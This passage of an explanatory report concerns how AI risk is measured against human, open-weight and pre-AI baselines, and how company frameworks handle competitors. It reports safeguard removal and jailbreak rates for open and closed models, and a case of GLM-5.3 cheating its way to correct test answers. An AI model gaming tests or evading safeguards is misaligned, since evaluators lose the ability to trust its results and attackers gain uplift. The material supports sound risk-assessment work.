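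SecureBio has since written a harder test, World-Class Bio, about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol had outscored every expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, but SecureBio found that it needed human input because its judgement was limited.

### When the attacker would have needed an expert

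For some attackers, the right comparator is an expert. Anthropic has one threshold for models that significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It has a second for models that would let a well-resourced team make new ones without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the second threshold, citing its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only someone with significant expertise would catch. Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher,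 but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

Every team in this exercise had the model, so the result suggests that a specialist adds little once everyone has AI, although five teams are too few to be sure. To find out whether AI can replace the specialist, researchers would have to compare generalists who have the model with specialists who don't. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but nobody tested this.

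Even a model that only matched a specialist's work could add risk, because recruiting a specialist is difficult and dangerous for an attacker. The specialist may refuse or go to the police. A company's chatbot may also refuse, and the company may be monitoring its use, but a downloaded model with its safety training removed doesn't refuse and isn't monitored.

### What to report about the people

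Researchers usually describe the AI in these comparisons more carefully than the humans. *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines against a checklist covering their design, execution and reporting. It found that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably. Many claims of "superhuman" performance are therefore based on weak measurements of human ability.

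A separate reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), asks AI developers to state:

- how many people took the test, what their qualifications were and how the researchers recruited them;
- what resources they could use;
- how well they did, and how their test differed from the model's;
- why the summary uses a figure such as the 80th percentile, if it is neither the average nor the statistic reported for the model;
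- why there is no human baseline, if there is none, and what readers can compare the score with instead.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against this standard. Each included some of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports.

The experts' 22.1% and o3's 43.8% on the VCT are not directly comparable, because the experts answered questions matched to their specialities while o3 took the whole test. SecureBio also compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that person had answered, and o3 beat 94% of the virologists. This comparison is fairer, but an individual's score can be unreliable if it is based on only a few questions. On World-Class Bio, the only expert GPT-5.5 failed to beat had answered just two questions.

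### Persuasion and what it replaces

In persuasion, the alternative to AI is often human work. A political campaign may choose between AI and paid canvassers, or it may use AI to contact people it would otherwise not have contacted. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in total, that allow both comparisons.

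In the first three, people in an online survey rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. They were not told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject, which shows roughly how ratings would have changed without a persuasive message. The AI persuaders moved opinions about 13 points further than the neutral chat did. The table shows how human persuaders compared.

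| Human persuaders | Shift compared with neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The last row adds up to slightly more than 13 because it uses only the second experiment, in which AI did a little better.

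A campaign that replaced its canvassers with AI would gain about 6 points per conversation. If it used AI to talk to people it could not otherwise have reached, it would gain about 13. Suppose canvassers could reach 1,000 people and AI could reach those 1,000 and 99,000 more. The average gain would be 12.8 points, almost the same as if canvassers had reached no one. Comparing AI with a skilled human therefore greatly understates its effect when AI mainly increases the number of conversations. This calculation assumes that 100,000 people would agree to a long text chat (the median in the experiments was 14 minutes), and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that these conditions are easy to reproduce outside a paid survey.

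The AI's lead also depended on how fast and how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at a human pace and length, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The full-speed AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12, so the advantage probably came from the amount of information rather than from better rhetoric.

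The human persuaders may have been at a disadvantage because they could not paste in prepared text, as a real campaign worker might, and because they were strangers to the people they talked to. A live conversation is also a different test from a single written message. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 review that found early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, while *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites more recent studies in which AI beat paid persuaders and political consultants.

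Most of the effect had faded five to ten months later, when AI's effect was down to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence, which is the basis for the statement that AI was more than three times as effective. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

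Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the effect of AI persuasion on society depends on what it displaces, since much political advocacy is already selective or misleading. More persuasion therefore does not always mean more harm. Some of the models they tested made more accurate claims than the human persuaders and others made far less accurate ones, but the people being persuaded mostly could not tell the difference.

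### When AI replaces a human process

An organisation that replaces human work with AI needs to know how many mistakes the humans were making, but often nobody has measured this. Measuring it requires correct answers to compare the work against, and *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives four reasons why these may be missing. They may be impossible to know, as when a court refuses someone bail and never learns what that person would have done if released. They may take years to emerge, or cost too much to establish. The organisation may also be unwilling to collect them, perhaps because the results would embarrass its staff.

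Their framework therefore compares the AI with the existing process without deciding which is right. It looks at three things:

- Predictability is whether a system gives similar answers when someone repeats or rewords the same input.
- Capability covers results on standard tests, speed, cost and agreement with human reviewers.
- Interaction dominance is how systems perform against each other in structured games, such as trying to change each other's minds.

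One system counts as better than another only if it is at least as good on every chosen measure and better on at least one. If each system is better on at least one measure, the two are incomparable under the framework.

This is a practical way to find differences, but it cannot show which system makes fewer mistakes. A program that gave every application three out of five would be perfectly predictable but useless. Agreement with human reviewers has a similar weakness, because an AI that copied their prejudices would score well.

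Chen and colleagues apply the framework to an organisation in which two people independently score each application. If their scores differ by more than a set amount, a third person resolves the disagreement. The organisation wants to replace one of the first two reviewers with an AI. An invented example shows why it should compare the whole process and not just the reviewers. Suppose each human misses a serious flaw 20% of the time and the AI misses it 10% of the time:

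- With two humans whose mistakes are independent, both miss the flaw 4% of the time.
- With one human and the AI, both miss it 2% of the time if their mistakes are independent, and up to 10% if they tend to overlook the same things.
- With two copies of the same AI, both may miss it 10% of the time, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

The AI is twice as accurate as a human reviewer, but an all-AI process could let through two and a half times as many flawed applications as the old process.

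Chen and colleagues suggest saving expensive expert checks for critical or high-risk cases in which human and AI reviewers disagree. This is an efficient way to learn which reviewer is right in those cases. But reviewers who both miss the same flaw will agree, so the organisation also needs to check a random sample of the applications on which their scores matched.

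## New models measured against models already available

A company about to release a model can run the same tests of dangerous capabilities on it and on existing models to check whether it scores higher than any model people can already use. In the invented example, this means comparing the new model's 7% with the open-weight model's 6%, a difference that a controlled trial would need about 9,500 people per group to detect. Models are much easier to test than people because researchers can put the same hundreds of questions to each one several times within days, but the result is a difference in test scores rather than in successful attacks.

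The design suits decisions about open weights, which a developer has to get right before release. Tse and colleagues therefore want tests before an open release to use a lower capability threshold for concern than tests of a closed model. Comparing the model with existing ones shows whether the release would make anything new permanently available. The best open-weight model represents what attackers already have permanently, while the best closed model represents what they might get by tricking a company's chatbot, at least until the company notices.

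### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI used this design in August 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* notes that earlier reports on open models had measured how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates are of little use for judging what attackers could do after removing the refusals. On one set of questions about biological attacks, the released gpt-oss scored zero only because it would not answer.

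To estimate the worst case, the researchers therefore trained a copy of the larger model to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

In biology, they compared this worst-case version with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed o3. They used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the public one. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level in its safety framework at which it expects a model to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

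| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on the stages of a biological attack | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four SecureBio tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |

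For hacking, the researchers compared gpt-oss only with o3. The extra training hardly improved gpt-oss's results on professional-level puzzles, and they stayed below o3's. In simulated attacks on whole networks, every model failed every time unless the researchers gave it hints. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time or giving up too early, which training on hacking did not fix.

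The researchers did not test other open models of the time on hacking, so we can't tell from the results whether gpt-oss added anything to what those models could already do. gpt-oss was probably below OpenAI's danger level for hacking, because it did no better in the tests than o3, which OpenAI considered well below that level. This is a judgement about absolute capability, and it depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly.

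In this study, OpenAI gave more weight than in earlier releases to "differential harm", the change in malicious capability relative to existing technology, because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after an open release. Being unable to intervene is also a good reason for a strict absolute limit, since nobody could correct a mistake about the total risk. OpenAI accepted this point and warned that a series of small steps could eventually reach a dangerous level.

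The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a little biological capability but did not substantially advance the frontier. Their findings contributed to the decision to release it, along with other factors such as who might misuse it and how.

OpenAI did not give the other open models the same extra training or tools as gpt-oss, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. For a company deciding whether to release a model, this errs on the side of caution. Other limitations could have made gpt-oss look too safe. The training dataset was fairly small and the tools were basic, so a determined attacker might have got more out of the model. OpenAI was also assessing its own product. SecureBio's tests were a partial outside check, but they covered only one of the three open models because Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis.

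### How far behind open models are

By 2026, several groups were reporting such comparisons as a time lag. They find the first closed model that reached an open model's score and count the months between the two releases.

The most detailed figures on hacking come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

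*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by a second government body, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also puts the model level with Opus 4.6 in hacking. In overall ability, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a longer estimate of the lag in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was the best open-weight model at hacking and scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. For general ability, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

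These estimates conflict on whether open models are further behind in hacking than in other skills. Epoch AI's figures suggest that they are, while CAISI's suggest the opposite. They used different tests and looked at different models, and closed models improved sharply between the two estimates. AISI describes the jumps in hacking ability with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, as among the largest it has seen. It warned in July that its four-to-seven-month result did not predict how soon open models would catch up with them. The fall in the estimated gap from 2025 is therefore weak evidence that open models are steadily catching up.

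The lag also changes from day to day. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model overall, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared. Measuring the lag on the day of release therefore usually gives the most favorable figure for open models. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. That would widen the gap in technology, but not the gap between the models available to attackers.

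### How long a closed model's protections can matter

Refusals, monitoring and restricted access on a closed model can prevent misuse only until an equally capable open model appears, because attackers who can run the open model then no longer need the closed one. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without protections.

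In the invented example, with 100 attempts a year and $10 million of damage per success, perfect protections on the new model prevent up to $10 million of damage a year, because they lower attackers' chance of success from 7% to 6%. If an open model catches up after six months, the protections prevent at most $5 million in total. If the new model had instead raised the chance of success to 12%, they would prevent up to $30 million over the same six months. The benefit depends on how far ahead the closed model is as well as how long it stays ahead, and a lag in months measures only how long it stays ahead.

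The clearest real case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). GLM-5.3, an open model with similarly strong abilities, came out about five months after the announcement. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and has an interest in showing that its restrictions worked, but the five-month gap is close to Epoch AI's independent estimate.

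Finding a flaw protects people only once the software's maker has fixed it and users have installed the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 analyzed security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A five-month head start is much less useful if defenders spend most of it finding flaws and leave the repairs until the end.

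### Why equal scores can mean different risks

The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." Although GLM-5.2 is less capable, it is more useful than Opus 4.7 to an attacker who can't get past the refusals.

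GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, whereas SaferAI saw no refusals. The wording of SaferAI's tasks probably explains the difference, because GLM-5.2 also refused none of the ten CAISI tasks that asked it to build an attack on a known flaw without stating a malicious purpose. Anyone who runs the weights can remove the refusals, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model.

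Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its protections, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues still got past them between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques, all of which failed against Claude models with their protections on. Other closed models have done worse than Claude. The Next Web reports that Far.ai, another nonprofit, found hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, when it tested xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can at least repair those weaknesses for every user at once.

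Price matters too. At advertised prices, one full run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

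Repeated attempts can make up for some of a cheap model's weakness. For $85, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times. If the model succeeded in 2% of runs and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 76%. Often the runs are not independent, because a model that always gets stuck at the same step gains nothing from trying again. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three quarters of those at professional level. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

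Test scores also don't measure how many people use a model. If two models score the same on every test, but one needs rented servers and the other comes in a free phone app, the app will probably lead to more attempts at misuse and so to more expected harm.

A model that matches another's capability may also do less harm than people expect. In early October 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview without the disaster that some had predicted. By the end of the month, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, he still largely stood by this view but called himself nervous about it in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). Model comparisons usually measure whether a model can find flaws, but Lambert points out that an attacker who finds a flaw in Firefox still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

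### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A benchmark, or standard test, is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. It then hides differences between them. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview show how much the choice of test matters:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| School-level competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 92.9% |
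| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive Diamond) | 39.3% | 65.6% |
| Translating software between programming languages (PortBench) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Building attacks on known browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 57.2% |

A developer who reported only the first two rows could truthfully describe the models as almost equal. The last row is much more relevant to whether openly releasing a model like Mythos Preview would help attackers.

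CAISI reduces this problem by combining many tests with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates the chance of success as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On the scale CAISI uses for its charts, a model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving any given task. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one solves it 91% of the time. If the weaker model solves it 99% of the time, the stronger one solves it 99.9% of the time. The same lead in ability produces a gap of 41 percentage points on the first task and less than one percentage point on the second.

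Very hard tests hide differences in the same way. If the weaker model has a 0.1% chance of success and the stronger one has a 1% chance, both will probably score zero in a short test. In the gpt-oss study, the simulated networks on which every model failed without hints therefore don't show which model was closer to succeeding.

A combined score is also limited, because one number may not describe a model's ability on every task. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench by 57.2% to 40.7%, but GPT-5.5 did better on the hacking puzzles, by 70.5% to 65.6%. Two models with the same combined score could therefore help attackers with different parts of an attack. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, places GLM-5.2 in a similar range to GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 but finds it less reliable. In a set of long, multi-step attacks, the model often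 completed the early stages but solved none of the challenges.

### Getting the best out of each model

An evaluator may draw out one model's abilities better than another's. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt recommended by Z.ai, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. That difference is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring models on any of those tests, so a different prompt could have changed the models' ranking.

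The software around a model can have a similar effect. In a test by the security company Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 problems and tied with some closed models, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Claude Opus solved 35 when it ran inside Graphistry's system, so its seven-problem lead reflects Graphistry's engineering as well as the model.

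Cheating can inflate a model's score. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 broke the rules to reach some right answers in tests by Irregular. OpenAI had tried to prevent such cheating in the gpt-oss study by blocking websites that contained solutions to the hacking puzzles.

Open models pose a further difficulty because other people can keep improving them. According to Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same underlying model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from later training. Yet it more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of building attacks. By contrast, OpenAI's extra training had barely improved gpt-oss at hacking a year earlier. A worst-case estimate therefore depends heavily on the model and on how much effort the evaluator puts into training it, and someone with more resources may later exceed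 that estimate.

AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. If so, defenders have somewhat less time than the four to seven months it measured.

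## Whether the baseline should move as AI spreads

Each capable open-weight model gives attackers a better alternative, so a later model adds less risk when researchers compare it with that alternative. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025) describes two possible baselines. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so it moves whenever a more dangerous one comes out. In the invented example, the new model's 7% is 5 percentage points above the pre-AI baseline (search, at 2%) and 1 percentage point above the post-AI baseline (the open-weight model, at 6%).

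Chen and Alaga's review found that developers' policies do not consistently specify which baseline they use. Some critics would ignore both differences and put a limit on the 7% itself.

### The case for a moving baseline

A restriction that doesn't reduce risk only takes away a model's benefits. Suppose a company's new model would give attackers a 6% chance of success, the same as the open-weight model. If the company withholds it, attackers can download the open-weight model instead, while the doctors and programmers who would have used the new model go without it.

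A fixed baseline can also lead regulators to block almost every useful model as AI improves. If they allowed a model to add at most 2 percentage points over search, they would have to block a new model at 5%, even though it would help attackers less than the one attackers can already download.

The Frontier Model Forum adds that companies would struggle to keep to a fixed standard without industry-wide or international rules, because rivals with weaker safeguards could get ahead. It also notes that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If cheaper laboratory equipment raised attackers' success rate with search from 2% to 4%, a researcher who still used 2% as the baseline would wrongly attribute the extra 2 points to AI. Researchers can avoid this mistake without a post-AI baseline by measuring how well people do today with search and no AI.

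Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) extends the argument from single models to whole companies. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a policy that lets it continue developing AI.

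*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk mainly for existing dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, and not for new ones, such as an AI system escaping human control.

### The case for a fixed baseline

With a moving baseline, the total risk can grow a great deal without any single release looking dangerous. If attackers start with a 2% chance of success using search, and each of ten new open-weight models raises the latest figure by a tenth, their chance of success ends up at about 5.2%.

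| Release | Attackers' success rate | Rise over previous baseline | Rise over search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.20% | 0.20 points | 0.20 points |
| 5th | 3.22% | 0.29 points | 1.22 points |
| 7th | 3.90% | 0.35 points | 1.90 points |
| 8th | 4.29% | 0.39 points | 2.29 points |
| 10th | 5.19% | 0.47 points | 3.19 points |

The tenth model raises attackers' success rate by less than half a point over the ninth, but attackers now succeed about 2.6 times as often as they did with search. A limit of 1 point over the best available model would not have stopped any of these releases, while a limit of 2 points over search would have stopped the eighth.

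The Frontier Model Forum calls this build-up "risk creep". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* compares it to the frog that fails to notice the water heating up, because the total can rise across the industry without anyone detecting it. Even with a moving baseline, anyone who kept every result could calculate the total, since the ten rises over the previous baseline add up to exactly 3.19 points. Risk creeps because each company checks its own rise and nobody is responsible for adding the rises together.

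A company can also stay under a limit on each release by releasing more often. It could split a model that would raise risk by 20% into two successive models that each raise it by just under 10%. A yearly limit for each company would stop this, but it would not limit the total increase across the industry. If ten companies each raised the risk by 1% a month, the risk would more than triple in a year.

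Raman and colleagues think comparing a new model with other available models is useful, but should not be the only comparison. They warn that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk, and they worry especially about open weights. A company can withdraw a closed model, which lowers the baseline, but an open-weight model raises it permanently. They therefore reject any policy that justifies an open release by comparing it with the same developer's previous open release, calling this "a slippery slope". Leaving a company's own models out of its baseline would stop it from using one release to justify the next, but two companies could still take turns, each citing the other's latest model.

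The fixed baseline also has a weakness, because it doesn't show how much blocking a new model would reduce the risk. If regulators blocked the eighth model in the table, attackers would still have the seventh, and their success rate would fall only from 4.29% to 3.90%. The comparison with search correctly shows that the danger has more than doubled, but reducing it may by then require other measures, such as better screening of DNA orders or faster repair of software. Chen and Alaga recommend that developers prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

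The steady 10% is an assumption, and real risk need not grow this way. Many releases add nothing to the best model available, and defences can improve between releases. Researchers have to measure how fast risk is actually growing, and they cannot do so if they always use the latest model as the baseline.

### The case for absolute limits

Some critics reject marginal risk altogether because they think other people's recklessness doesn't excuse one's own. If a laboratory were so careless that it had a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month, or about 11% a year, nobody would accept another laboratory's equal carelessness as a reason for it to carry on.

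A correct calculation of marginal risk would not excuse the laboratory either. With both laboratories running, the chance of a pandemic is about 21% a year, so closing one still cuts it by about 10 percentage points. The second laboratory seems to excuse the first only if we wrongly assume that its accidents would replace the first one's rather than add to them.

Marginal risk is more misleading when any one of several developers could cause the whole disaster. Suppose three companies each have an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. They are equally likely to get there first, the first such system decides the outcome, and each company has only a 10% chance of making its system safe. The chance of catastrophe depends on how many companies take part:

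| Companies | Chance that someone builds the system | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

Each of the three adds only 2.88 points to the risk that the other two would create anyway. Together they account for 8.64 points on this method, so more than 80 points of an 89-point risk are attributed to none of them. This happens because the catastrophe is overdetermined, meaning that it has more than one sufficient cause, so removing any one of them changes the risk little.

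The right comparator therefore depends on who is deciding. A single company controls only its own 2.88 points. A government that could stop all three companies, or an agreement among them, controls all 89.28 points, so the comparator should be a world in which none of them goes ahead. A company that cites its small marginal risk as a reason not to regulate it is using a figure that applies only to its own decision, not to the government's.

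Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. No single mine could have prevented the disease by protecting the worker, because exposure at the other four would still have caused it. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every mine liable. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI companies could be held liable in the same way, particularly a company that recognised a risk, introduced protections and then weakened them because a competitor had none.

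The same three-company model also shows why a careful developer might refuse to stop alone. Suppose one company has a 50% chance of making its system safe while the others still have 10%. With all three taking part, the chance of catastrophe is about 76%. If the careful company drops out, it rises to 86.4%. In this model, the company lowers the risk by taking part if its chance of making its system safe is above roughly 19%.

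This calculation puts Anthropic's argument in numbers. It assumes that Anthropic is much safer than its rivals and that its participation doesn't make them hurry, neither of which the company can easily prove. Even if both are true, a 76% chance of catastrophe is intolerable, so the calculation supports a binding rule for every company at least as strongly as it supports letting Anthropic continue.

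### What company frameworks say

The table summarises the clauses about competitors' models that Williams and colleagues found in six companies' frameworks in October 2025. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) has since counted the published versions of each framework. These counts show where the 2025 wording may be out of date.

| Company | Clause in October 2025 | Position by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
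| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones | Rewritten in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones | Same version |
| Google DeepMind | It might lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security | One newer version |
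| Meta | A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if it "uniquely enables" a catastrophe | One newer version |
| Microsoft | It considers uplift beyond available tools, including open-weight models | One newer version |
| Amazon | It considers "material uplift" beyond public research or existing tools, such as internet search | Same version |

Meta's 2025 test made it hardest to show that a model was too dangerous. A model was uniquely enabling only if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, neither would meet that definition, because the attack could go ahead with the other. The asbestos mines would not meet it either. Williams and colleagues note that Meta did not make clear how it applied the definition, so the company may have been stricter with models in practice.

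OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets an absolute rule that the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. As an exception, OpenAI can relax its safeguards because of a competitor, but only if it rigorously confirms the competitor's position, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change publicly, and remains more protective than the competitor. These conditions prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but how far it may relax its safeguards still depends on what the least careful developer does.

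The framework was still in use in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and in September the company applied it to Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold indefinitely. The company gave its own models' abilities and a recent security incident as the reasons, and did not make the pause depend on what competitors were doing. A company may therefore not always use a clause that lets it lower its standards to match its rivals'.

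Anthropic has changed its position most. In 2023, it allowed itself to loosen restrictions in response to a competitor only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. In October 2024, it broadened this exception to cover any competitor that passed a threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless protections would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to meet that standard regardless of what other developers do. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

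Some of the new policy remains unconditional. For example, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against misuse for known biological and chemical weapons. It also defines one threshold for new weapons by comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. This baseline is fixed, but it is not strictly a world without AI, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

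For AI that could automate AI research, Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with AI this capable can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary. Here the comparison with competitors raises standards. But neither commitment applies if even one serious competitor is close behind and careless, which is the kind of situation Anthropic says it wants to prepare for. The company says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases.

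The evidence on whether standards are slipping in general is worrying but indirect. Zhu compared 12 pairs of successive framework versions and found that 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. In their own accounts, companies did not clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. An AI system did the first round of coding and Zhu reviewed only part of it individually, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The study also did not measure how many changes were responses to competitors. Still, it shows that an outsider who relied on companies' announcements would miss many of the changes.

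### Whether matching a competitor adds no risk

The clauses assume that a company can lower its protections to a competitor's level without making the world more dangerous. To know this, the company would have to establish how capable the competitor's model is and how well that model's protections work. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to do this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not say for certain whether the model had crossed Anthropic's own threshold. Competitors also keep some of their protections secret, and a company that would save money by relaxing its safeguards has a reason to judge theirs to be weak.

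These difficulties apply mainly to closed models. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, and anyone with enough skill can remove its refusals, so a company can be fairly confident that a competitor's open model will not resist attackers for long.

Even with perfect information, the total risk from misuse stays the same only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues identify three:

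- Attackers know about the competitor's less protected model. This is questionable, because they may know only the most famous chatbots, or may not realise what the other model can do.
- Attackers can switch to it cheaply. This is also questionable, especially if they would have to give up an ordinary app and run an open-weight model on rented hardware.
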